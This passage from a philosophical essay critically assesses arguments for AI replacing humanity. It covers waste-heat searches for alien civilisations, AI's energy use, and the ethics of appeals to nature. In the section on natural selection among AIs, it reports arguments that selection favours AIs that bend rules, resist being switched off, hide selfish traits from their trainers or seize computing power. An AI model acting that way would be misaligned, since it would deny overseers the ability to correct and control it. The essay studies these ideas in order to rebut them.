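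A civilisation that spread to many stars would be easier to find. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in roughly 100 million years, about 1 per cent of the galaxy's age. If expansion is normal, we might expect most galaxies to be either empty of such civilisations or full of them. The search could also find machines that had replaced their makers, because they would give off heat too.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies using WISE, a NASA space telescope that surveyed the whole sky in infrared. None had a civilisation that turned more than 85 per cent of its galaxy's starlight into heat that WISE could detect. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with a figure above 50 per cent, but warm dust can produce the same glow. One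 of the fifty, Arp 220, is a well-known galaxy where stars are forming rapidly among thick dust.

These limits still allow a civilisation to use a third of the starlight in every galaxy. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set much tighter limits for 19,617 nearby galaxies. They treated all of each galaxy's infrared light as possible waste heat and calculated the largest civilisation it could conceal. If a survey finds no such civilisation in N suitable galaxies, the share of galaxies that have one is below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. Huang and colleagues concluded that at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 has a civilisation whose waste heat, at about room temperature, equals 21 per cent or more of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

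Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* that this method can only set limits on a civilisation's size, not detect one. Huang's team excluded galaxies whose infrared colours suggested intense star formation or a bright central black hole, but a galaxy full of Dyson spheres could have similar colours. Huang and colleagues had noticed this problem, and report that their limits barely changed when they included those galaxies.

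Curtis and colleagues studied fewer galaxies in more detail, modelling the stars, dust and central black hole of 129 galaxies from ultraviolet to infrared light. Dyson spheres would both dim the starlight and add infrared light, a combination that ordinary galaxy models cannot easily reproduce. When the team added artificial signals to the data, they could detect civilisations that used as little as 4 or 5 per cent of the light of a galaxy with little star formation. They found no sign of a civilisation in any of the real galaxies. In galaxies with little star formation and no dominant bright centre, any warm Dyson spheres typically capture less than 0.3 per cent of the starlight. Because the sample is small, the survey can only rule out that more than 2.6 per cent of galaxies host civilisations using a quarter of the starlight.

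Other kinds of search have given similar results. According to Curtis and colleagues, Brian Lacki searched a catalogue covering about 3 million galaxies in 2016 for any enclosed so completely that they would glow only just above the temperature of empty space. He found none. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) used counts of radio sources to estimate that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies sends out artificial radio signals with the power of a whole galaxy.

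### The Project Hephaistos candidates

Searches of individual stars briefly looked more promising. *Project Hephaistos* (2024) reported seven possible Dyson spheres. The researchers had searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years of Earth for more infrared light than a normal star emits. All seven candidates were small, cool stars called M dwarfs, with an infrared excess equal to about 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light. Dust around a young star could produce such an excess, but these stars did not look young.

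*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) soon pointed to a simpler explanation. Three of the seven candidates, A, B and G, had radio sources close to them in the sky, which suggested that distant galaxies lay behind them. WISE images are blurry at the relevant wavelengths, so the light of a dusty galaxy could easily merge with that of a star in front of it. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the candidate stars were ordinary M dwarfs, and added three weaker candidates, H, I and J.

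The James Webb Space Telescope, whose images are much sharper, then observed D and E. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report that each star has a galaxy behind it, about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) away in the sky. The galaxies produce about 90 and 80 per cent of the light at a wavelength of 10 micrometres. A Dyson sphere as warm as the earlier data suggested would be so close to its star that the two would appear as a single point even in Webb's images.

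*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) assessed the other candidates using existing images and radio surveys.

| Candidates | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E and G | Background galaxy confirmed |
| B and C | Background galaxy very likely |
| A | Radio source suggests a background galaxy |
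| H and J | Evidence ambiguous |
| F and I | No obvious sign of a background galaxy |

Candidates F and I are not strong, since Ren and colleagues had also found no obvious background galaxy in the existing images of D and E. Even if one of them were a Dyson sphere, a single case among 5 million stars would show that Dyson spheres are possible, but would give little support to the idea that physics drives matter towards forming them.

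### What the silence can and cannot show

The surveys count strongly against the claim that physics makes galaxy-wide energy use a common outcome. The galaxies in Huang's sample are typically about 280 million light years away, so we see them as they were when the universe had reached 98 per cent of its present age. Their civilisations, if any, had nearly as much time to expand as any in the Milky Way. Mills and colleagues note that many researchers aren't puzzled by the failure to detect alien radio signals, because astronomers have searched so little of the sky and the radio spectrum. That explanation doesn't work as well for galaxy-scale waste heat, which a civilisation could hide only by sending its energy somewhere astronomers have not looked.

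The silence doesn't show which step fails. Life may rarely begin, or rarely become intelligent. Intelligent species may destroy themselves, or have no wish to spread. Only some of these possibilities contradict premise 2, but all contradict Verdon's stronger claim that the universe favours civilisations that capture more and more free energy.

None of these surveys could detect a civilisation that used little energy. Humanity uses about 19 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 880 years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) argues that this limits energy use on a planet but not in space, where a civilisation could spread its heat over a much larger area. A species that stayed on its planet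 and stopped increasing its energy use might last for millions of years without producing enough heat for WISE to detect. The galaxy may contain many such intelligent species, but they would be poor evidence for a drive towards energy use.

A better reply for successionists is that humanity may be early. In a version that Robin Hanson and colleagues developed in 2021, civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they would arrive soon after the light that showed them coming. Anyone they had not yet reached would therefore tend to see an empty sky. This would explain the silence even if successful civilisations normally expand. But Hanson's model relies on Carter's hard steps to make such civilisations rare, so a successionist who adopts it has to accept that matter hardly ever becomes intelligent, however much energy flows through it.

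## Would a law of rising complexity favour AI over humans?

Even if a law required the world's total complexity, or the total energy it dissipates, to keep rising, a successionist would still need premise 3, that the drive favours AI in place of humans. A law about a total does not specify what makes it up. Suppose human civilisation had 100 units of complexity and AI had 10. The total would reach 500 if humans died out and AI grew to 500, but also if humans stayed at 100 and AI grew to 400, or if AI remained a minor tool at 10 and human civilisation grew to 490.

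Similarly, the second law of thermodynamics forbids the total entropy of a sealed kitchen from falling, but it does not determine whether the oven, the refrigerator or the cat produces the most entropy.

### Old and new forms of life

A successionist could reply that newcomers have taken over at each stage of history. The writer David Shapiro, who used to accept this argument, goes through it in his November 2026 essay *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He borrows a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark. Life 1.0, which includes trees and insects, changes almost entirely through slow evolution. Life 2.0, mostly humans, can also learn and pass on knowledge. Life 3.0 would be machines that can redesign their hardware as well as their minds.

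Life 1.0 still makes up nearly all life, even though the scheme sounds like a series of replacements. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates how much carbon each major group of organisms contains.

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea (single cells that resemble bacteria) | 7 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled, such as amoebas) | 4 |
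| All animals | 2 |
| Humans (included in animals) | 0.06 |

Bacteria are the oldest or nearly the oldest kind of life in the table, and they outweigh all animals 35 to 1 and humans more than 1,000 to 1. Most of them live deep underground, according to BioNumbers' *Total bacteria biomass on Earth*, which makes them hard to count. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* reports an uncertainty of about ninefold for bacteria, compared with 1.2-fold for plants, so their true mass could be anywhere from about 8 billion to 630 billion tonnes. Even the lowest figure is four times the mass of all animals.

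Plants evolved long after bacteria and now outweigh them, so a newcomer can become dominant. But plants did not replace bacteria, and they depend on soil microbes for much of their nitrogen.

Other newcomers have done great damage. In *Scientific American*, Andrea Thompson reports the census's estimate that humans have reduced the mass of wild mammals sixfold and that of plants twofold. If so, the total mass of living things fell by almost half while human civilisation was growing more complex. Wild mammals suffered because people hunted them or took their land for farms, while bacteria two kilometres underground had nothing that anyone wanted. Humans' fate may likewise depend on whether AI systems compete with them for resources, and we cannot infer that from a law about totals.

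### AI in the planet's energy budget

The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of sunlight and turns nearly all of it into heat. This happens on bare rock and open sea as well as in forests, and it would continue if every living thing died. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That averages 0.055 TW over the year, less than five ten-millionths of the absorbed sunlight, and AI uses only part of that electricity.

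The table adds the IEA's projection for 2030 and its figure for all electricity, from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

| Use of energy | Average power | Compared with absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| All human energy use | 19 TW | 1 part in 6,400 |
| All electricity, 2025 | 3.3 TW | 1 part in 37,000 |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | 0.11 TW | 1 part in 1.1 million |
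| Data centres, 2025 | 0.055 TW | 1 part in 2.2 million |

Sunlight and electricity can fairly be compared because both are almost entirely free energy. More than 90 per cent of the energy in sunlight could in principle do work at the Earth's surface, but nearly all of it dissipates instead. A data centre that runs on solar power adds even less to the total than the table shows, since most of the light its panels collect would have become heat anyway.

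Painting an area of desert roughly the size of Singapore black could increase dissipation by as much as all the world's data centres do. Pale desert sand reflects about 40 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, and black paint perhaps 10 per cent. If each square metre of desert receives 250 watts of sunlight on average, the paint absorbs 75 watts more than the sand. Painting about 740 square kilometres would therefore produce an extra 55 gigawatts of heat. If physics favoured whichever future dissipates most, a world with AI would have little advantage over one without it.

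Growth could eventually change this. If data centres' electricity use kept rising by 17 per cent a year, as it did in 2025, in about 93 years it would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs. Growth on that scale would have to move into space because of the waste heat. AI could substantially increase dissipation there by building collectors around the Sun, because most sunlight leaves the solar system without hitting anything and the collectors would turn it into heat. But collectors that humans built with AI's help would do the same.

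A successionist who agrees with what Verdon told Hsu could ignore dissipation and count only the energy a civilisation captures for its own use. That measure gives premise 3 more support. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres and receive roughly 8,600 TW of sunlight. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that into electricity would supply about 90 times as much energy as humanity uses now. AI systems trying to capture as much energy as possible would therefore have a reason to take this land, which people rely on for food.

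That reason weakens as a civilisation expands. The Sun emits more than two billion times the light that reaches the Earth, so AI systems with collectors around the Sun could leave the whole planet to humans and lose less than a billionth of their supply. Only a law that made matter capture every available joule would rule this out. Life has not come close to that in more than three billion years, since photosynthesis stores less than 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

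### Capability, cost and energy

Verdon's argument also assumes that greater intelligence goes with greater energy use. Recent progress in AI shows that this isn't always true. The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen steeply as models and chips have improved. In an invented example, the cost of an AI's answer to a hard science question might fall from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750.

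The price of using a model covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity, and it can fall without any change in energy use if a company accepts a smaller profit. But the price limits how much electricity the company can use without losing money. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, four hundredths of a cent buys 4 watt-hours. A human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses that much in 12 minutes. At that price, a person who thinks about the question for half an hour uses more energy on it than the AI does, leaving aside the energy that went into training the model and educating the person. If dissipation were what mattered, this would be a reason to prefer the person.

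Direct figures for energy show a similar trend. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

Total electricity use by AI-focused data centres nevertheless grew by 50 per cent in 2025. If every task had used a tenth as much energy as before, the new total would have been enough for 15 times as many tasks. The number of tasks probably grew by less than that because people also turned to more demanding uses. Generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

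AI's total energy use rose because customers wanted more from AI and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to supply it. A successionist may take the rise as a sign that the drive towards dissipation wins in the end, but if demand had grown more slowly than efficiency, AI would have become more capable while using less energy in total. The link between intelligence and energy use therefore depends on what people do with the energy that greater efficiency saves.

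Nor would a law of dissipation care whether the energy produced any intelligence. According to the IEA, a single rack of servers in an advanced AI data centre will soon give off as much heat as 30 domestic gas boilers. Thirty boilers would satisfy such a law equally well. (Energy rate density has the same defect, since it ranks a toaster above a brain.)

### A drive to dissipate that also saves energy

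In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (March 2026), Zhu and Zhu try to make AI's efficiency part of the argument from physics. They call the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". They write that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, that intelligence is the latest means of doing so, and that halting AI's growth would go against the nature of life. Yet they also warn that waste heat from computing could overwhelm the planet's ecology, and they recommend AI largely because it could reduce the heat that human society wastes.

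Zhu and Zhu begin their case for savings by arguing that one brain is very efficient, but billions of people waste energy on misunderstandings, bureaucracy and war. The number of possible pairs of people in an organisation grows roughly with the square of its size, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. They therefore want to delegate resource allocation, diplomacy and strategic planning to well-aligned AI systems. That would be AI succession in the sense that AI would steer the future, although they hope that human civilisation will survive.

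They put the energy accounts into an equation:

total dissipation = present human dissipation − energy saved by AI + energy used by AI.

In one example they give, AI saves 10 joules for every joule it uses. Using 0.2 TW for computing would then save 2 TW and reduce humanity's total power use from 19 TW to 17.2 TW. Their other example is shipping, where the computing needed to plan better routes takes far less energy than the fuel it saves. This is plausible for shipping, but the effect on the whole economy is less clear. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. It also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in the same year, which might cancel the savings.

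Even if AI did reduce waste heat, that saving and the imperative to dissipate could not both support the same argument. If matter ought to dissipate as much energy as it can, an AI that cuts waste heat makes things worse, and the wars and bureaucracies that Zhu and Zhu deplore are good. But if less waste heat is better, we should resist the tendency they describe in the first half of the paper, and it gives us no reason to let AI grow.

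Zhu and Zhu recommend a path that would hold total dissipation at or below today's level. That rules out reconciling the claims by saying that AI saves energy now so that civilisation can use much more later. Zhu and Zhu do expect savings to tempt people into further growth, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox. But people can enforce the recommended limit only if growth in dissipation isn't a physical imperative.

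A civilisation might also dissipate more energy in the long run by growing cautiously. One that used 20 TW for a million years would dissipate 200 times as much as one that used 1,000 TW for a century and then collapsed. This argument is consistent, but the choice makes little difference to the planet, which would go on turning 122,000 TW of sunlight into heat after either civilisation had gone.

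The most promising repair is to drop dissipation and aim for as much intelligence as possible from each joule, which is close to what Zhu and Zhu recommend. Many people could accept that goal, but it is a choice about what to value, and a law that favoured dissipation would work against it. The physics in the paper doesn't help either. Zhu and Zhu cite Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat for erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. This limits how efficient a computer that erases bits can be, but it doesn't push anyone to build computers or to use more energy than the minimum.

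### Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection provides a stronger argument for premise 3 because it can favour one kind of thing over another. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety presents this argument as a warning in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and wants people to counteract the process. The paper starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes or even living things.

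Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost users to faster and safer rivals, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. AI systems meet the conditions too. Armies, companies and individuals want different systems, developers base new models on old ones, and customers adopt some models more than others.

He argues that selection will often favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own designs at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend it. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. A selfish system need not be hostile, since making its owner dependent on it gives it the same advantage.

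An invented example shows how fast such a trait could spread. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI agents bend rules to get results, and that their design spreads 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation. After n generations the ratio of rule-benders to the rest is

(1/99) × 1.1<sup>n</sup>,

so they form a majority after 49 generations. That would take about half a century if developers released a new generation every year, but less than a year if a new generation appeared every week. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, especially once AIs design other AIs.

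Hendrycks then compares AIs with humans. Computer chips operate at least a million times as fast as neurons, and a mind that ran a million times as fast as ours would have the equivalent of 11 days to think during each second of a conversation. An AI can also copy itself exactly, while a human takes nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise one. He concludes that AIs will eventually outperform people at every kind of mental work, and that companies that rely on people will lose to companies that rely on AI.

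### Who does the selecting?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, but breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or prevented them from reproducing, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but when people decide which individuals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want.

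Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which to build, copy and withdraw. Developers also borrow ideas from rival systems and make large changes deliberately, whereas natural selection mostly builds on small inherited differences. Competition between companies doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines have become much safer while competing for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because a reputation for poor safety can ruin them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

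The aviation example shows that safety can improve under competition, but aviation's incentives are unusually good because the passengers who choose the airline are also the people who die in a crash. A company that buys a rule-bending AI agent may profit from it while others suffer the harm. People can also choose things that are bad for themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a "survival of the most addictive" among products that compete for attention.

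Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding. He answers that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that training cannot easily remove selfish traits from an AI that knows what its trainers are looking for. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so selection would first have to make a long line of AIs gradually more selfish without developers noticing and correcting the change.

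Much of this disagreement is about how well people can detect the traits they want to remove. In the invented example, if users discard 20 per cent of the rule-bending agents in each generation, the agents' relative growth falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, and they die out. If the agents hide their behaviour and users discard only 5 per cent, their relative growth is 1.1 × 0.95, or about 1.05, and they still take over, though more slowly. People could therefore reverse the direction of selection with better tests or stricter rules, which they could not do if a law of physics fixed it.

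Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if people lost control of AI reproduction, AIs that copied themselves and competed for computing power and money could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since armies may select AI systems for being lethal, just as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting. Their reassurance weakens as people hand more of the design and selection of AI systems to AIs, although an AI that planned its successors would not be selecting blindly either.

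Even this grim outcome would not bring the rise in complexity that successionists promise. Selection favours whatever spreads, and parasites have often spread by becoming simpler. If AI programs evolved without human control, the most successful might be small ones that are good at stealing computing power. If such programs displaced humanity, the world could end up with less intelligence than before.

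Selection among AIs is also different from AIs replacing humans. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early 20th century but only about 3 million by 1960, because engines took over their work and owners stopped breeding them. People don't need an employer's permission to have children, so losing their work to machines would not by itself make humans disappear.

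Shapiro expects machines to surpass people in practically every ability that matters, but he thinks replacement is unlikely because people want to survive and would not invest in their own successor. He suggests people might use superintelligence to become healthier and more capable while remaining human. But replacement could happen without investors intending it. Shapiro describes how people could delegate a little more each year until machines made the important decisions, though he is not convinced this will happen. Humans would be in the position of Butler's horses if AI systems, or a few people who owned them, came to control the land, food and energy that everyone else needs to live.

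## Is a process good because it is natural?

Natural selection favoured the smallpox virus for thousands of years, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared it eradicated. Hardly anyone thinks people should have left it alone. So even if premises 1 to 3 were true, and some tendency in nature favoured AI over humans, people might still have good reason to resist it. A successionist also needs premise 4, which says that such a tendency deserves acceptance. Premise 4 often relies on the word "natural", which has several meanings.

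### What "natural" can mean

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Nature* (1874), distinguished two main meanings of "nature". The first is everything that happens or could happen, together with its causes, and it includes whatever people do. Mill's example is that a ship floats by the same laws as a tree blown into the water by the wind. It is pointless to tell people to follow nature in this sense, because they can't do anything else. Mill notes that someone who swallows poison obeys the laws of nature as fully as someone who eats a meal. A data centre is natural in this sense, but so are a law against data centres and the act of shutting one down, so resisting AI is as natural as building it.

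In the second meaning, nature is only what happens without deliberate human action. AI isn't natural by this definition, since engineers build it on purpose. Following nature in this sense also isn't a rule people could live by, because ploughing a field, wearing clothes and putting up a lightning rod all interfere with it. Mill argues that if the natural course of things were already perfect, any action could only make it worse.

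AI is natural under the first meaning, but so is everything else. The second meaning is closer to what people mean when they speak approvingly of natural food or landscapes, and it excludes AI. An appeal to nature can seem to support AI succession if it counts AI as natural under the first meaning and then gives it the approval people attach to the second.

The philosopher G. E. Moore considered two narrower meanings of "natural" in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Natural" can mean normal, as when doctors treat health as the natural state of the body. But Moore points out that the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was far from normal. "Natural" can also mean necessary for life, as when people recommend a life without luxuries. AI is natural in neither sense, since we know of it only on Earth, where life existed without it for more than three billion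 years.

The word "law" causes similar confusion. It can mean a description of what happens, such as the law of gravitation, or a rule that people ought to follow but can break, such as a speed limit. The second law of thermodynamics is a description. Nobody can break it, so nobody needs encouragement to obey it. When Zhu and Zhu warn that halting AI's growth would go against the nature of life, they treat a description as if it were a rule.

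Mill also thought nature was a terrible model for human conduct. Every living thing dies, many slowly and in pain. If something is right to do because it happens in nature, he asks, why shouldn't people kill and cause pain too? More than 99 per cent of the species that ever lived have died out, which is a far more reliable pattern than the growth of intelligence. Anyone who wants people to promote intelligence and prevent extinctions must have a reason other than naturalness for choosing between the two patterns. Mill noticed that religious writers also picked out the parts of nature they already liked and treated them as signs of what God wanted.

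He did think "follow nature" contained one piece of sensible advice, which is to study nature. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no railing, for example, should pay attention to the laws of balance. This may be the fairest reading of Verdon's advice to lean into a thermodynamic bias, because people who know how things tend to go can get more done. But such knowledge is as useful for bad aims as for good ones. If energy use does tend to grow, knowing this would help people who want to slow AI down as well as people who want to speed it up.

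### Hume's gap and Moore's open question

In *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the philosopher David Hume complained that moral writers begin with statements about what is and then, without explanation, switch to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to give a reason for the switch. Modern readers usually take him to mean that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from facts alone.

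Hume's own example of the problem is a case of succession. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling grows until it overtops and destroys its parent. The two trees are related in the same way as a murdered parent and the child who killed them, yet nobody accuses the sapling of a crime. Hume concluded that the wrongness of the murder cannot lie in the relation, and that people find it only by consulting their own feelings about the act. Successionists therefore can't show that replacing humanity is good by pointing out that offspring replace their parents throughout nature, nor can their opponents show that it is wrong just by calling it parricide.

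Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant to claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some think he only denied that people could discover good and bad by reasoning without feelings. On this reading, someone who already has moral feelings could draw moral conclusions from facts, as Hume often did. This makes arguments from nature easier to defend, but their success then depends on how people feel about the facts, and most people would feel horror at the extinction of humanity.

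Moore argued that being good is not the same thing as being more evolved. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether something more evolved is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the question makes sense, and people can disagree about the answer. Moore thought the same test would work against any attempt to define goodness as a natural property, and he called such attempts the naturalistic fallacy.

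Hume's and Moore's arguments, which people often treat as one, apply to different ways of deriving ethics from physics. Hume's is about inference. It applies to someone who reasons that the universe favours intelligence, so people should promote it, because a claim about what people should do doesn't follow from a claim about what happens. Someone who defines the good as whatever the universe favours avoids this problem, because the definition already contains the conclusion. Moore's argument, which is about the meaning of "good", applies to that definition, since whether what the universe favours is good is obviously still an open question.

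Neither argument forbids a third route, which is to state a value openly and defend it. Many moral philosophers do this. A person who believes that only pleasure is good can admit that this is neither a fact of physics nor true by definition, and then argue for it. In the argument for AI succession, the bridge premise has to play this part. Verdon's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* has roughly this form:

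1. The universe favours matter that captures more free energy.
2. People ought to promote what the universe favours.
3. Therefore people ought to help this process accelerate.

Verdon supports the first step at length, never states the second, and moves to the third in a single sentence, where he says that one goal of e/acc is "to not only acknowledge" the principle but also to help it accelerate. Later, he writes that the human form is too restrictive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Here he states the value openly, but as a condition, so readers who don't share that aim have no reason yet to agree with him.

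The general claim that a process is good because it is natural would be hard to defend. Rusting, cooling and ageing are also natural, and few people think they have a duty to promote them. A successionist therefore has a stronger argument if they name one particular thing that deserves to be promoted.

### Three possible bridge premises

The first candidate is that people should promote entropy production. This stays closest to thermodynamics, but it implies that burning down a forest is good. A hectare of mature forest might hold 200 tonnes of dry wood and leaves, which release about 3.6 trillion joules when they burn. A person gives off heat at about 100 watts, or roughly 250 billion joules in 80 years. Both release their heat at about the same outdoor temperature, so an arsonist could produce as much entropy in an afternoon as 14 people do in their whole lives.

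A defender could answer that the long run matters more. Forests are darker than grassland and absorb perhaps 20 watts more sunlight per square metre. That is 200 kilowatts per hectare, enough to match the heat of the fire in about seven months. If grass would replace the burnt trees, the principle might therefore imply that we should protect the forest. But the only reason would be that the forest is dark, and that reason would apply equally to a freshly tarred car park.

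Verdon's more recent measure of progress, the amount of free energy that a civilisation captures, at least excludes wildfires. But suppose one civilisation uses 20 trillion watts and its people are mostly content, while another uses 40 trillion watts and runs on slave labour. By this measure, the second is further ahead. Verdon defends the measure by saying that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. But progress isn't one either, because instruments can measure how many watts a civilisation uses but not whether it is better than another. His reason for ignoring suffering would therefore apply equally to progress.

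The second candidate is that people should promote complexity. This advice depends on how complexity is measured, since energy rate density ranks lawn mowers above people and functional information depends on the choice of function. The writer Rudolf Laine, a critic of successionism, suggests taking any proposed ultimate value and imagining as much of it as possible. The ideal would be random noise if complexity means the length of the shortest description, a thin cloud of gas if it means entropy, and a motionless universe at absolute zero if it means the opposite of entropy.

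Successionists can reply that they want a rich mixture of order and variety that no formula captures yet. That is reasonable, because people also value health without an exact formula for it. But variety can be harmful. A tumour often contains many genetically different populations of cells, so removing it makes the patient's body less varied. Nobody would object to the surgery, since people value complexity in a body for what it allows the body to do.

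The third candidate premise, that people should promote intelligence, is the most attractive. Intelligence has produced medicine, music and mathematics, and many people would think a universe without minds was a waste. However, intelligence does not appear in any law of physics, and physicists have no unit for it, so someone who adopts this premise is stating their own values rather than deriving them from thermodynamics.

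The claim that more intelligence is better needs qualifications before it supports AI succession. Intelligence can help a torturer as well as a doctor, so its value seems to depend partly on its use. And a duty to create more intelligence doesn't give the more intelligent a right to displace the less intelligent. Almost everyone rejects such a right among humans, and wouldn't let a more intelligent person take over a less intelligent neighbour's house.

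### Spencer and his critics

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer built the most ambitious earlier ethics of this kind. He described evolution in planets, animals and societies as a passage from uniform, loosely connected matter to varied and organised matter. He attributed this change to what he called the persistence of force, his version of the conservation of energy. Spencer looked forward to a final equilibrium as the highest state of the universe, but in the late 1850s the physicist John Tyndall told him that it would be the end of all life. Spencer later wrote that this staggered him and left him in low spirits for days.

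Spencer thought that conduct became more ethical as it evolved, with people fighting less and cooperating more. Moore objects in *Naturalistic Ethics* that Spencer shows only that some conduct is more evolved, then writes as if he had shown that it is better. But Moore also credits Spencer with arguing elsewhere that producing more life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. That is a bridge premise, and it makes the appeal to evolution largely unnecessary. Suppose 1,000 barely enjoyable lives contain one unit of pleasure each and 100 happy lives contain 20 each. The second group has twice as much pleasure and a tenth as much life, so a person who values pleasure should prefer it even if evolution leads to the first.

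Moore accepts that evolution may have brought improvement so far. But people can know this only if they can already tell better from worse, in which case they can judge AI directly. He adds that natural selection favours whatever is fittest to survive, which need not be fit for any good purpose. If the Earth cooled, the same laws that produced humans could let a species we think far inferior outlive us. Moore calls the progress of life "a temporary accident" that depended on particular conditions, and he sees no reason to expect those conditions to last.

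Spencer's friend Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, attacked evolutionary ethics in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. Huxley said that the ethical progress of society depends on "combating" the cosmic process, by which he meant above all the struggle for existence. In *Evolution and ethics and other essays*, he granted that evolution may explain how people came to have both good and evil tendencies, but argued that it gave them no better reason than they had before to prefer the good ones.

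Huxley's critics thought he had separated humans from nature too sharply. The Spectator argued in May 1893 that evolution shapes moral rules just as it shapes a falcon's beak and wing, so people who follow those rules are modifying the process, not fighting it. Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, worried that humanity might lose if it really did fight the whole cosmos. Huxley had compared civilisation to a garden that people must defend against wild nature. In *Evolution and Ethics* (1898), the American philosopher John Dewey replied that a gardener uses one part of nature to change another, with water and sunlight from the same world as the weeds.

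These replies correct Huxley, but they don't support the case for AI succession. If moral rules are part of evolution, so are treaties that restrict AI and parents' wish for their grandchildren to have a future. Dewey's gardener and the weeds are both natural, so the gardener needs some other basis for deciding what to grow.

### Energy as a moral rule

Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, proposed an ethics based on thermodynamics. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ostwald, Wilhelm (1853–1932)*, he argued that value would mean nothing in a world where time could run backwards. Nobody would need to take care of a vase, for example, if it could put itself back together. In the real world, dissipated free energy cannot be recovered. Ostwald therefore argued for an energetic imperative to use energy and not waste it. He wanted it to replace Immanuel Kant's categorical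 imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

On this basis, Ostwald campaigned for an international language and standard paper sizes, which would save effort, and opposed war as a waste of energy. But in 1914 he signed a manifesto in which 93 German scholars and artists defended their country's conduct in the First World War. The energetic imperative couldn't determine if the war was justified, because whether a war wastes energy depends on what someone thinks is worth fighting for.

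The sociologist Max Weber (1909), in *“Energetic” Theories of Culture*, praised Ostwald's gift for presentation but strongly criticized his theory. According to the abstract of *Ostwald, Weber und die 'energetischen Grundlagen' der Kulturwissenschaft*, Ostwald wanted to describe culture in terms of efficiency, and ranked science highest because it achieves the most with the least energy. Weber thought Ostwald treated the methods of natural science as absolute and turned a scientific picture of the world into a philosophy of life.

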